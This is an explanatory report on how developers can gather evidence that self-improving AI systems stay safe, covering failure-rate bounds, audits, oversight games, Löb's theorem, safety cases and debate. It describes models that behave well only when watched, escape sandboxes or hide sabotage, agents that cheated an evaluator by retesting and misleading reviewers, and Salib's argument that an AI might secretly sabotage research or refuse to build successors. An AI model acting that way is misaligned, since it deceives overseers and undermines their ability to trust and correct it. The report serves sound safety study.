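AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that once cheap computing lets testers run enough trials, the doubt mostly shifts to whether the test set-up and the method of judging answers are trustworthy. If an AI grader notices only half of a model's failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If it never notices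 one kind of failure, no number of trials provides evidence about that kind.

Littlewood and Strigini also deny setting a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software. The strength of the claim that evidence can support, and the confidence it justifies, depend on the system and on what engineers know about similar ones. This puts AI developers at a disadvantage, because they know much less about why a neural network behaves as it does than an aircraft maker knows about its flight software.

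### Where AI systems break the assumptions

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent, but a set of 10,000 tests often consists of variations on far fewer scenarios. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If the system treats every rewording alike, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 300 failures a day to 30,000. In general, with k versions of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between their results, n tests are equivalent to about n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, these 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 920.

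Failures after release may also be related. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so whatever makes one copy fail can make the others fail. An average of 300 failures a day could mean no failures for most of a year and then 100,000 in one afternoon, too many for staff to handle one by one.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Anthropic's four break-ins amount to roughly one per 120 million transcripts, yet Claude Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 percent of its simulated hacking runs. Both figures can be correct because they describe different mixes of tasks, but neither predicts what will happen when a customer uses the model for something new. Bridge builders allow for the unexpected by designing for heavier loads than they foresee. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no equivalent of a heavier load, because it fails on particular combinations of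 events rather than under increasing stress.

Unlike flight software, a language model might behave better when it is being watched. Suppose a misaligned model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 trials count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate is ten times higher. If it recognises every test, none of the trials count, and running more won't help.

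### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives another way to measure the value of a clean result. It asks how much more likely an aligned system is to pass than a misaligned one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new system is misaligned, and that aligned systems always pass the audit. If misaligned systems pass it 90 percent of the time, the chance of misalignment after a pass is

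(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.1 percent.

The audit has barely changed the estimate. If misaligned systems pass only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 1.1 percent, a real improvement.

A second audit of that quality would lower the figure to about 0.11 percent, provided it could catch a system that had fooled the first. A system that passed because it recognised the test will probably recognise the next one too, so a second pass would add almost no evidence.

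Passing an audit can even be evidence of misalignment. Aligned systems sometimes fail because they make mistakes, whereas a misaligned system that can predict what auditors look for may avoid such mistakes. If aligned systems pass 80 percent of the time and misaligned ones 90 percent, a pass raises a 10 percent probability of misalignment to 11 percent.

The value of an audit depends mostly on how often misaligned systems pass it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest group of models, AI auditors missed the planted flaw about 78 percent of the time. At that rate, a pass lowers the estimated probability that a system is misaligned from 10 percent to only about 8 percent.

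*Affirmative safety* gives an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000. To reduce a 10 percent probability of misalignment to that limit, an audit would have to pass no more than about 9 in 100,000 misaligned systems. Demonstrating such a low miss rate would require testing the audit on about 33,000 models with planted flaws and catching every one. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. Even if an audit had caught all 56, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 5 percent, which would reduce the 10 percent probability to 0.6 percent. That would be valuable evidence, but the remaining probability would still be nearly 600 times the limit.

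The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. If an observer gave a system a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, that estimate falls to 9.1 percent after the system passes the better of the two audits. An estimate of 1 percent falls to 0.1 percent. This is probably one reason why developers and their critics can read the same test results and still disagree widely. More tests of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement unless both sides agree on how often a misaligned system would pass.

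### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that finds no failures still gives some information about how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to predict failures that its tests are too small to catch. For each prompt, it estimates an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses in every trial may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that behaviour.

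They then look at how the highest of these probabilities, q, grows as they add prompts. In their data, −ln q tends to shrink by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have about a 1-in-460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance. The developer can therefore predict the behaviour before observing it.

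The forecasts were good but rough. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the settings they tried for these forecasts, about a third underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method had similar success with power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself to outside systems. But those tests used multiple-choice questions, and choosing a harmful answer is very different from taking a harmful action during a week-long task.

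The largest deployment they studied was a thousand times the size of the test. A developer with 10,000 tests and a million tasks a day would reach that limit in ten days. The researchers think the method can go further but haven't shown it, and they assume that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If a model recognises tests, its elicitation probabilities describe how it behaves in tests, so the curve gives a precise forecast of that behaviour rather than of its behaviour in real use.

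Engels and colleagues in Tegmark's group extrapolate to more capable systems instead of more tasks. They had language models play games in which one model tries to evade oversight by a weaker one. They used Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, to measure how each side's skill grows with general ability. From this they estimated how often a chain of overseers, each watching a model slightly stronger than itself, would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer. The estimate was 51.7 percent for a debating game, where a judge who guesses is right 50 percent of the time. It was 10 percent for finding sabotage hidden in code and 9.4 percent for preventing an escape in a simulated AI company.

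In the Guardian, Tegmark put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent, close to the failure rates in the last two games. The games don't support so strong a claim, because the models were told to play a villain and, in the escape game, another language model decided who had won. Engels and colleagues call the games simplified and want to repeat the work in more realistic settings, which would make the method much more useful than its first results.

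They also consider how long control would last if the danger recurred with each new system. If each system has a probability p of escaping control for good, and a new one arrives every τ months, the chance of still being in control halves every τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) months. With a 1 percent risk per system and a new system every two months, that half-life is about eleven and a half years. A half-life of 1,000 years would require a risk of about 1 in 8,700 per system, and demonstrating that from the record alone would take some 26,000 consecutive systems without an escape.

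## Whether the evidence still holds after the system improves itself

Test results apply to one checkpoint, and a self-improving system keeps replacing that checkpoint. A developer may spend a month showing that a model is contained and aligned, have it work on its successor, and a month later be running a system that nobody has tested. The developer then has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

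The line between one version and the next isn't always clear. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's account of using early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones. The successor may therefore be a checkpoint of the same model, only a few weeks newer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that recursive improvement can also run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than a single program. If an agent rewrites the automated tests, the evidence changes even though the model's version number stays the same.

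### What carries over

Some kinds of evidence survive an update much better than others:

| Evidence about the old version | When it still holds for the new one |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof about the enclosure's software | Nobody has changed that software or the machines it runs on |
| Failed attempts to escape | The new version is no better at hacking |
| Clean behavioural tests | The new training left behaviour in those situations unchanged |
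| Readings from a probe of internal activity | The same pattern still means the same thing in the new weights |
| An audit's success at finding planted flaws | The new version is no better at hiding flaws |

Only the proof does not depend on the model inside the enclosure. Self-improvement is meant to make the new version more capable, and several of the other conditions tend to fail when it is.

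Tests of the old version can't justify more confidence in the new version than the developer has in the update itself. Suppose 300,000 clean trials have bounded the old version's failure rate at 1 in 100,000. The developer then retrains the model and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the retraining changed something important. If it did, the old trials don't bound the new version's failure rate. Another million trials of the old version wouldn't reduce that 1 percent chance. The developer needs trials of the new version, or a better reason to think the retraining was harmless.

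Successive versions of a model can behave very differently. In Anthropic's simulations of its hacking incidents, severe harm rose from 22 percent of runs with Claude Opus 4.7 to 39 percent with Opus 4.8, while attempts to leave the sandbox fell from 48 to 35 percent. Assuming that the Opus 4.7 results also held for its successor would have meant underestimating severe harm and overestimating attempts to leave the sandbox.

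Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its policy allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. This is sensible for small updates. Between reports, it must provide a separate analysis only for released models that are significantly more capable and internal models that are significantly riskier. But a retrained model can behave worse without being more capable, and the company might not discover the greater risk unless it repeats the behavioural tests.

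### Fifty generations

Even a small risk of misalignment at each update compounds over many updates. Suppose each aligned version produces an aligned successor with probability 0.99, and a misaligned version never does. The chance that the system is still aligned after n generations is 0.99^n, or about 0.61 after 50 generations. To be 99 percent confident that the fiftieth generation is aligned, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 per generation.

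This calculation assumes the errors are independent, which may be too pessimistic. Perhaps the 1 percent is the chance that the developer's whole method is unsound, and a sound method works every time. Then the chance of success after 50 generations is still 99 percent, because the developer takes the risk only once.

It could also be too optimistic, because later versions may be harder to check. If the failure rate starts at 1 percent and grows by a twentieth with each generation, it reaches about 11 percent by the fiftieth generation, and the chance that the system is still aligned falls to about 12 percent.

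The other assumption is that nobody ever repairs a misaligned version. If a is the chance that an aligned version has a misaligned successor, and r is the chance that the developer finds and fixes a misaligned version before the next generation, then in the long run the share of generations that are aligned is

r / (r + a).

When a is 1 percent, even a mediocre repair rate helps a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues' AI auditors found about 22 percent of the planted flaws in their hardest models. A repair rate of 22 percent would keep about 96 percent of generations aligned.

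That result is encouraging, but it assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching a flaw. A flaw that escapes one audit because it is well hidden will probably escape the next. The formula also leaves out what a misaligned version does before anyone repairs it. If that version helps build and test its successor, the repair rate may fall to almost zero just when the developer needs repairs. A developer who counts on repair should therefore keep an earlier checkpoint, and the tools to retrain from it, where the current version can't change them.

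### Adopting only changes that are provably good

A proof has no failure rate within its assumptions, so fifty proofs in a row are as good as one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this idea in *Gödel Machines* (2003), a design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. His later survey, *2006* (2007), describes the parts:

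1. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings.
2. The designers also give it a utility function, a formula that scores how well things are going. They can choose any formula they like.
3. A proof searcher, which is itself part of the code, works through pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof.
4. When it finds a valid proof that making the rewrite now will give higher expected utility than continuing to search, the program makes the rewrite.

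The comparison in the last step makes the design so strict. The program has to prove that making a rewrite now is better than waiting for a possible better one, so improving on the present code isn't enough. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the utility function, even if it deletes the proof searcher.

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* acknowledges that a Gödel machine can make only those improvements to itself whose usefulness can be proved. This would rule out almost everything that has improved AI in practice. For example, researchers adopt a new way of filtering training data because the resulting model does better on tests, and nobody can derive that result from axioms.

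The Gödel machine design also doesn't make a system aligned. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, every proved rewrite makes the machine better at maximizing that incomplete function. At best, the machine would preserve whatever alignment it had at the start.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even this limited kind of preservation is hard to prove. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that a theorem of the logician Martin Löb obstructs the most direct way of formalizing this.

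Take an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that covers at least ordinary arithmetic. It considers building a successor that uses the same system and obeys the same rule but thinks faster. Approving the successor looks easy, but the agent can't do it:

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
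2. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, since a faster successor is useful precisely because it will find plans that the agent hasn't. It needs an argument that covers all of them.
3. For every possible action, that argument needs the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". The agent has to prove this statement in T, because it accepts no other kind of proof.
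4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T can already prove φ.
5. If the agent could prove the statement for every action, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including wrecking the laboratory. T would then contradict itself as soon as it also proved that some action was unsafe.
6. So if T is consistent and can prove any action unsafe, the agent can't complete the argument and has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

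The theorem is surprising because "if T proves φ, then φ" looks like a modest statement of trust. To prove the theorem, suppose T proves that statement, and let S be a self-referential sentence equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ". Combined with the starting assumption, this gives "if T proves S, then φ". That sentence is equivalent to S, so T proves S and therefore φ.

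One partial solution is to let the successor use weaker axioms. If T₀ is the original system, each stronger system, Tₖ₊₁, is Tₖ plus the assumption that everything Tₖ proves is true. An agent that uses T₅₀ can approve a successor that uses T₄₉, and so on down to T₀. This allows only fifty generations of successors, and each has to reason from weaker axioms than its predecessor, even though it is supposed to be an improvement.

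Another approach is to reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way, and they sketch some basic positive results. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version given the chance. One result concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response to everything it might observe. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

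Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything at the start, so no later version does any new thinking that it would have to trust. They therefore also consider an agent that chooses each response separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, the agent presses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its other choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − q) dollars from pressing green. When q is above two thirds, it presses red, although two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. To prove that the agent trusts itself, they have to assume that it never fails to coordinate in this way, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

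One objection to this line of work, which seems right, is that real systems don't reason this way. Engineers approve a new model because it did well in tests, and a language model that helps them doesn't wait for a formal proof before acting. Löb's theorem therefore won't stop anyone from building a successor, but developers also don't get the certainty that made proof attractive. They still have to use tests to estimate each generation's failure rate.

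### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI system might have reason not to build a more capable successor if it is hard to ensure that the successor will share its goals. He applies the usual argument for fearing advanced AI to the AI itself, which would have the same worry about its successor that humans have about AI.

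In his example, an AI that makes paper clips considers building a more capable one. If it gives the new system a copy of its objective, and each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for steel. If both systems share a single objective, training may still teach the new one to value something else. The original might have learned to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards, while the successor learns to value casting. The original would then see the successor as wasting the world's metal.

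Salib supports this with an experiment on a system that researchers rewarded for opening chests. During training, chests always outnumbered keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the system kept collecting keys it didn't need.

What happens next depends on the order in which AI systems learn to recognise this danger, improve themselves, and align a successor. Salib thinks they will probably learn in that order, since most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. A system that recognised the danger but couldn't yet avoid it would hold off on improving itself. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AI systems.

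So far this hasn't happened. Progress has sped up, and models routinely help to build their successors. Salib could reply that people are directing this work, and he explicitly excludes tools that lack a model of their own goals from his argument. That defence keeps the argument intact but makes it much less useful to a developer, because recursive improvement can happen through thousands of narrow tasks without any single system deciding whether there should be a successor.

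The argument also works best for a system that can stop progress by refusing to help build its successor. A current model can expect its developer to replace it within months whether it helps or not. If it cared about its goals, it would help whenever helping made the successor more likely to share them, even if the chance was small either way. It would also have a reason to secretly influence the successor's training, which is worse for the developer than a refusal.

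Salib also suggests that AI systems might protect themselves by spoiling researchers' data and adding bugs to their code to slow human progress. He presents this as a way they might save people from building something worse. But a developer couldn't easily tell this sabotage from any other kind. It would also ruin the evidence about alignment as well as the capabilities research, so an AI that declines to improve itself is reassuring only if it does so openly.

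### When AI systems help to produce the evidence

Developers already use models to align other models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and other faults in language models with minimal human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tackled ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking.

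For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their findings and tried again. They never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

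Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, so raising a model from 0.4 to 0.85 out of 1 would score 75 percent. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60 percent.

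The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's own summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any, but the comparison favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

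The part of the experiment most relevant to successors tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, scores 72 percent.

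This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiment, where the automated audit was a final check that nobody had used to choose a method. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, so the 65 percent is the best of many attempts at a known target. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that training on test-like scenarios can improve a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. The successor was also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on a general capabilities index. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where they might expect a production model to pick up new faults.

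The rule against damaging a model's other abilities was also loose. All ten main methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. This hardly matters in a single experiment, but if a developer compared each generation only with the one before, a loss of 10 points could pass five times in a row and add up to 50. The same could happen with a safety score, so developers also need to compare each new version with a fixed baseline.

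A monitor, built on Opus 4.8 like the agents, confirmed that they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent retested the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but says that future models may not.

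Chen and colleagues also worry about failures that nobody has a test for, since the agents would have no score to improve. Failures that appear only after days of work are also hard to fix, because each attempt would take days. Capabilities are often quicker to measure, so alignment could improve steadily with each generation and still fall behind capabilities.

Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, models may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may also be very good at deception. It recommends that developers across the industry then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence, but it does not promise to do so itself. Anthropic has since said that it reached that threshold of AI capability, so by its own account the warning applies now.

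Even a modest chance of manipulation can make a good audit much less useful. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and an audit passes every aligned system but only 10 percent of misaligned ones. A pass reduces the chance of misalignment to about 1.1 percent. If an earlier model helps run the audit and has a one-in-five chance of faking a pass whenever its successor is misaligned, a pass reduces the chance only to about 3 percent. Making the audit itself perfect would lower that only to about 2.2 percent, because the earlier model could still fake a pass.

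*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. But that reason may itself depend on evidence that an earlier model assessed, so people have to check at least some of the evidence at each generation themselves, starting from the raw transcripts and training records.

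### Rules for approving a successor

Because old results may not carry over to a new version, the simplest rule is to repeat the tests at every generation. This only works if the tests finish before the next version arrives. If a full audit takes four weeks and a new version arrives every two, the developer will have replaced the tested model twice by the time the results are ready. The developer then has to slow down or settle for a shorter audit. Repeating the tests also doesn't help with manipulated evidence if the same models run them each time.

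Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, propose that a person must approve every successor before a developer creates or uses it. Before a research project starts, people would sort the AI's expected actions by risk. Routine work could go ahead at full speed, but changing how the developer trains the next model, or the evaluations it has to pass, would require a written case and human approval. Controlling changes to the evaluations is especially useful because a system could otherwise make its successor look safer without changing it.

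They prefer this to a moratorium, which they think would need agreement from every leading developer in every major jurisdiction and a way to verify it. Others want to limit the process itself. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement in September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Four days later, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) called for an immediate limit on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

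An older red line is stricter than requiring approval but less strict than a full ban. In Beijing in 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on a rule against AI systems copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The word "assistance" makes this stricter than the proposal from Ginns and colleagues, because a system could design, train and test its successor with a manager's approval but hardly any human assistance. However, the statement doesn't specify how much a person has to do, and Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

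The benefit of approval depends on how often the reviewer would catch a bad successor, so approval from someone who can't follow the evidence adds nothing. In the simple case where each generation has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of staying aligned for 50 generations is 61 percent if the reviewer catches no bad successors, about 78 percent if they catch half, and about 95 percent if they catch nine in ten.

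There are signs that people are already losing track of AI development work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also quote an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad request and a person supervises and approves the results, whether or not the person understands them.

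Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and propose testing for understanding. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible for it. They would have to answer without help from AI. If they couldn't explain the design and how it works, development of that piece would stop until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release anything.

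This would make human approval much more meaningful, but the contributors wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that well. A team could therefore pass by showing that it knew exactly how it had built the successor and still be wrong about the successor's aims, so the approval would also have to rest on direct tests of the new version.

If the tests and the review together need a month per successor, 50 generations will take more than four years, however quickly the models could have produced them. That delay is the rule's main drawback for a developer in a race, though it would be one of the main benefits for those who called for a limit in September.

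## Putting the evidence into one argument

Before approving a successor, a reviewer might receive the results of a hacking test, an alignment audit, a summary of the training records and a proof about the firewall. Each covers a different risk, and someone has to decide whether together they justify going ahead. Many researchers want the developer to combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

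### What goes into a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim that names the system, the setting, the period and the harm. *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), one of the first papers to work out the method for advanced AI, gives a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe as an example of an acceptable limit. A developer whose model is about to work on its successor might claim that three months of this work on the company's own machines has less than a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

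Narrower claims support the top one. The developer might claim that the model can't send its weights out, that it can't corrupt the successor's training data without staff noticing, and that outsiders can't take control of it. The evidence for the second claim could be a drill in which engineers planted 200 corrupted files and staff found 196. The developer would then have to argue that missing four is acceptable. The document also lists assumptions, for example that nobody will reconfigure the machines during the three months. If an assumption stops being true, the case lapses, even if every test result was correct. Because the limit covers all the routes to catastrophe together, ten routes would have to average less than 1 in 10,000 each.

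An argument can easily omit the reasoning that connects its evidence to its claim. Suppose a model fails all 40 of its hacking exercises. To conclude that it can't break out, we also need to know that breaking out is at least as hard as the exercises and that the model was really trying. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three safety researchers at the University of York, found in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a published AI template skipped this step and went straight from the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

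Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer assess each part of a system alone and then assess how the parts could cause harm together. OpenAI's July incident shows why the second step matters. A safety case for a single agent could have been correct for nearly all of the agents and still failed to cover what they did once they shared a message board.

The method comes from older industries. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show how its particular plant meets it, from design through decommissioning. Clymer and colleagues take the risk matrix from aviation. This is a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity, and a worse outcome has to be rarer to be acceptable. They suggest a similar scale for AI, running from accidents that kill tens of people to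 humanity losing control altogether.

A safety case also changes what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe. A developer that only tests for known dangers releases the system if it finds nothing alarming, so neither an inconclusive test nor a danger that nobody thought of delays the release. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it has to claim that it has considered every serious danger and defend that claim, and it can't release the system if the evidence is inconclusive. This doesn't make the developer better at identifying unknown dangers, but it gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

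### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues divide the possible arguments into four kinds. The simplest is inability, the claim that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching. To show this, testers list the ways that a user or the system itself might cause one, then design proxy tasks that any model capable of causing a catastrophe in those ways should also be able to do. The argument requires the model to fail these tasks even after the developer has trained it on them, for instance with human demonstrations. The weak point is that users may combine the model with software the testers never thought to try.

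A control argument is that the system can't get past the restrictions on it, even if it could do harm without them. Testers assume that the system is doing its best to evade the restrictions, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting the system's aims. But the testers must be able to attack the restrictions as well as the system could.

The third kind, trustworthiness, is the claim that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't. The developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use, where millions of users may try harder to corrupt the system than the testers did, and a rare input may set off behaviour that no test revealed. Clymer and colleagues suggested two ways to show this. One is to argue that only a system deliberately waiting for a chance to cause harm would be dangerous, and then show that this system isn't doing so. The other is to examine the system's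 internal activity to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmless. They expected both to require fundamental advances in research.

Finally, people could defer to an AI adviser that vouches for the system, if the adviser's judgement is at least as reliable as that of human experts. Deference can't replace the third kind of argument, because the developer first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

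The inability argument fails first as capability grows, because it no longer holds once a model can do the proxy tasks, however well the model behaves. The control argument weakens more gradually, because the restrictions have to hold against an increasingly capable attacker. A trustworthiness argument can apply to a strong system, but much of the evidence for it depends on the system being weak, since a more capable system is better at recognising tests and hiding what it wants. Clymer and colleagues therefore expect developers to move from inability to control, then to trustworthiness and eventually to deference. They also rated sixteen specific arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

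The first stage is already ending. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic was less confident about the abilities of an unreleased model than it had been about earlier ones. Its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

### A sketch for an AI researcher that might cheat

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out in detail what a trustworthiness argument might look like. They consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. One copy discusses ideas with staff but can't run code. Another receives a question and works on it in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in which it does one or two weeks' worth of human work. It sends back something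 like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre.

The company trains the system through debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a person judges the debate, and the systems get rewards according to the verdict. In the version the sketch uses, one debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. A person who couldn't check a whole paper may still be able to check one small claim, so dishonesty should be a losing strategy. The safety case then makes four claims:

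1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. Near equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, the developer needs evidence that the debaters aren't holding back. A model could avoid a strategy, such as a good counterargument it is concealing from people, so that training never reinforces it. Its scores would then level off as they would at a real equilibrium. One proposed check is to train the estimator further while the prover stays fixed. If the prover's score doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees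 of this kind and expect to need new tools for examining models' internal activity.

The second claim faces the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a feasible amount of time. Under older debate rules, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw. The new rules should make that debater lose, but only if small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer. Otherwise the debate returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful. The human judges also have to be right often enough. In experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but by 2025 this hadn't carried over to debates where the debaters had little or no such advantage. The experiments therefore may not predict how well debate would work for a system whose advantage over its judges is mostly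 skill.

The third claim has some mathematics behind it. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, and k the delay before retraining responds, counted in decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most proportional to

ρ × k × √T.

The bound on the average loss per decision is therefore proportional to ρk/√T. After 10,000 decisions it is a hundredth of its starting value, and after a million it is a thousandth. But if a single decision can be disastrous, ρ is enormous, and the bound doesn't rule that decision out.

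This is why the fourth claim needs a setting where a few mistakes can't do much damage. If ε is 1 percent and the system answers 1,000 questions, it may get any ten wrong. Ten bad answers about how an agent should store its working notes would waste some time. But Buhl and colleagues include alignment research among the system's tasks, and a single false result about whether a successor is safe could matter more than the other 999 answers. A developer would therefore need a separate check on any result that it uses to approve a successor. The claim also assumes that the offline data centre is secure, but OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that the company had tested.

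Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument this way. They hope that combining this approach with independent evidence, such as staged temptations or studies of internal activity, could produce a decent case even if each part has flaws.

### What Anthropic argues about its own models

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a safety case for a model in actual use. Its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview concluded that the risk of the model contributing to serious harm through its own misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered six ways this might happen, including sabotage of safety research and poisoning the training data of later models. Its main argument goes roughly like this:

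1. To cause serious harm, the model has to attempt something harmful, and the attempt has to succeed.
2. Similar models haven't shown dangerous goals, and the training gave this one little reason to develop them.
3. Tests and monitored use inside the company found no such goals.
4. The model isn't good enough at keeping secrets to have hidden them.
5. For the same reason, monitoring would probably catch a harmful attempt.
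6. The overall risk is therefore very low.

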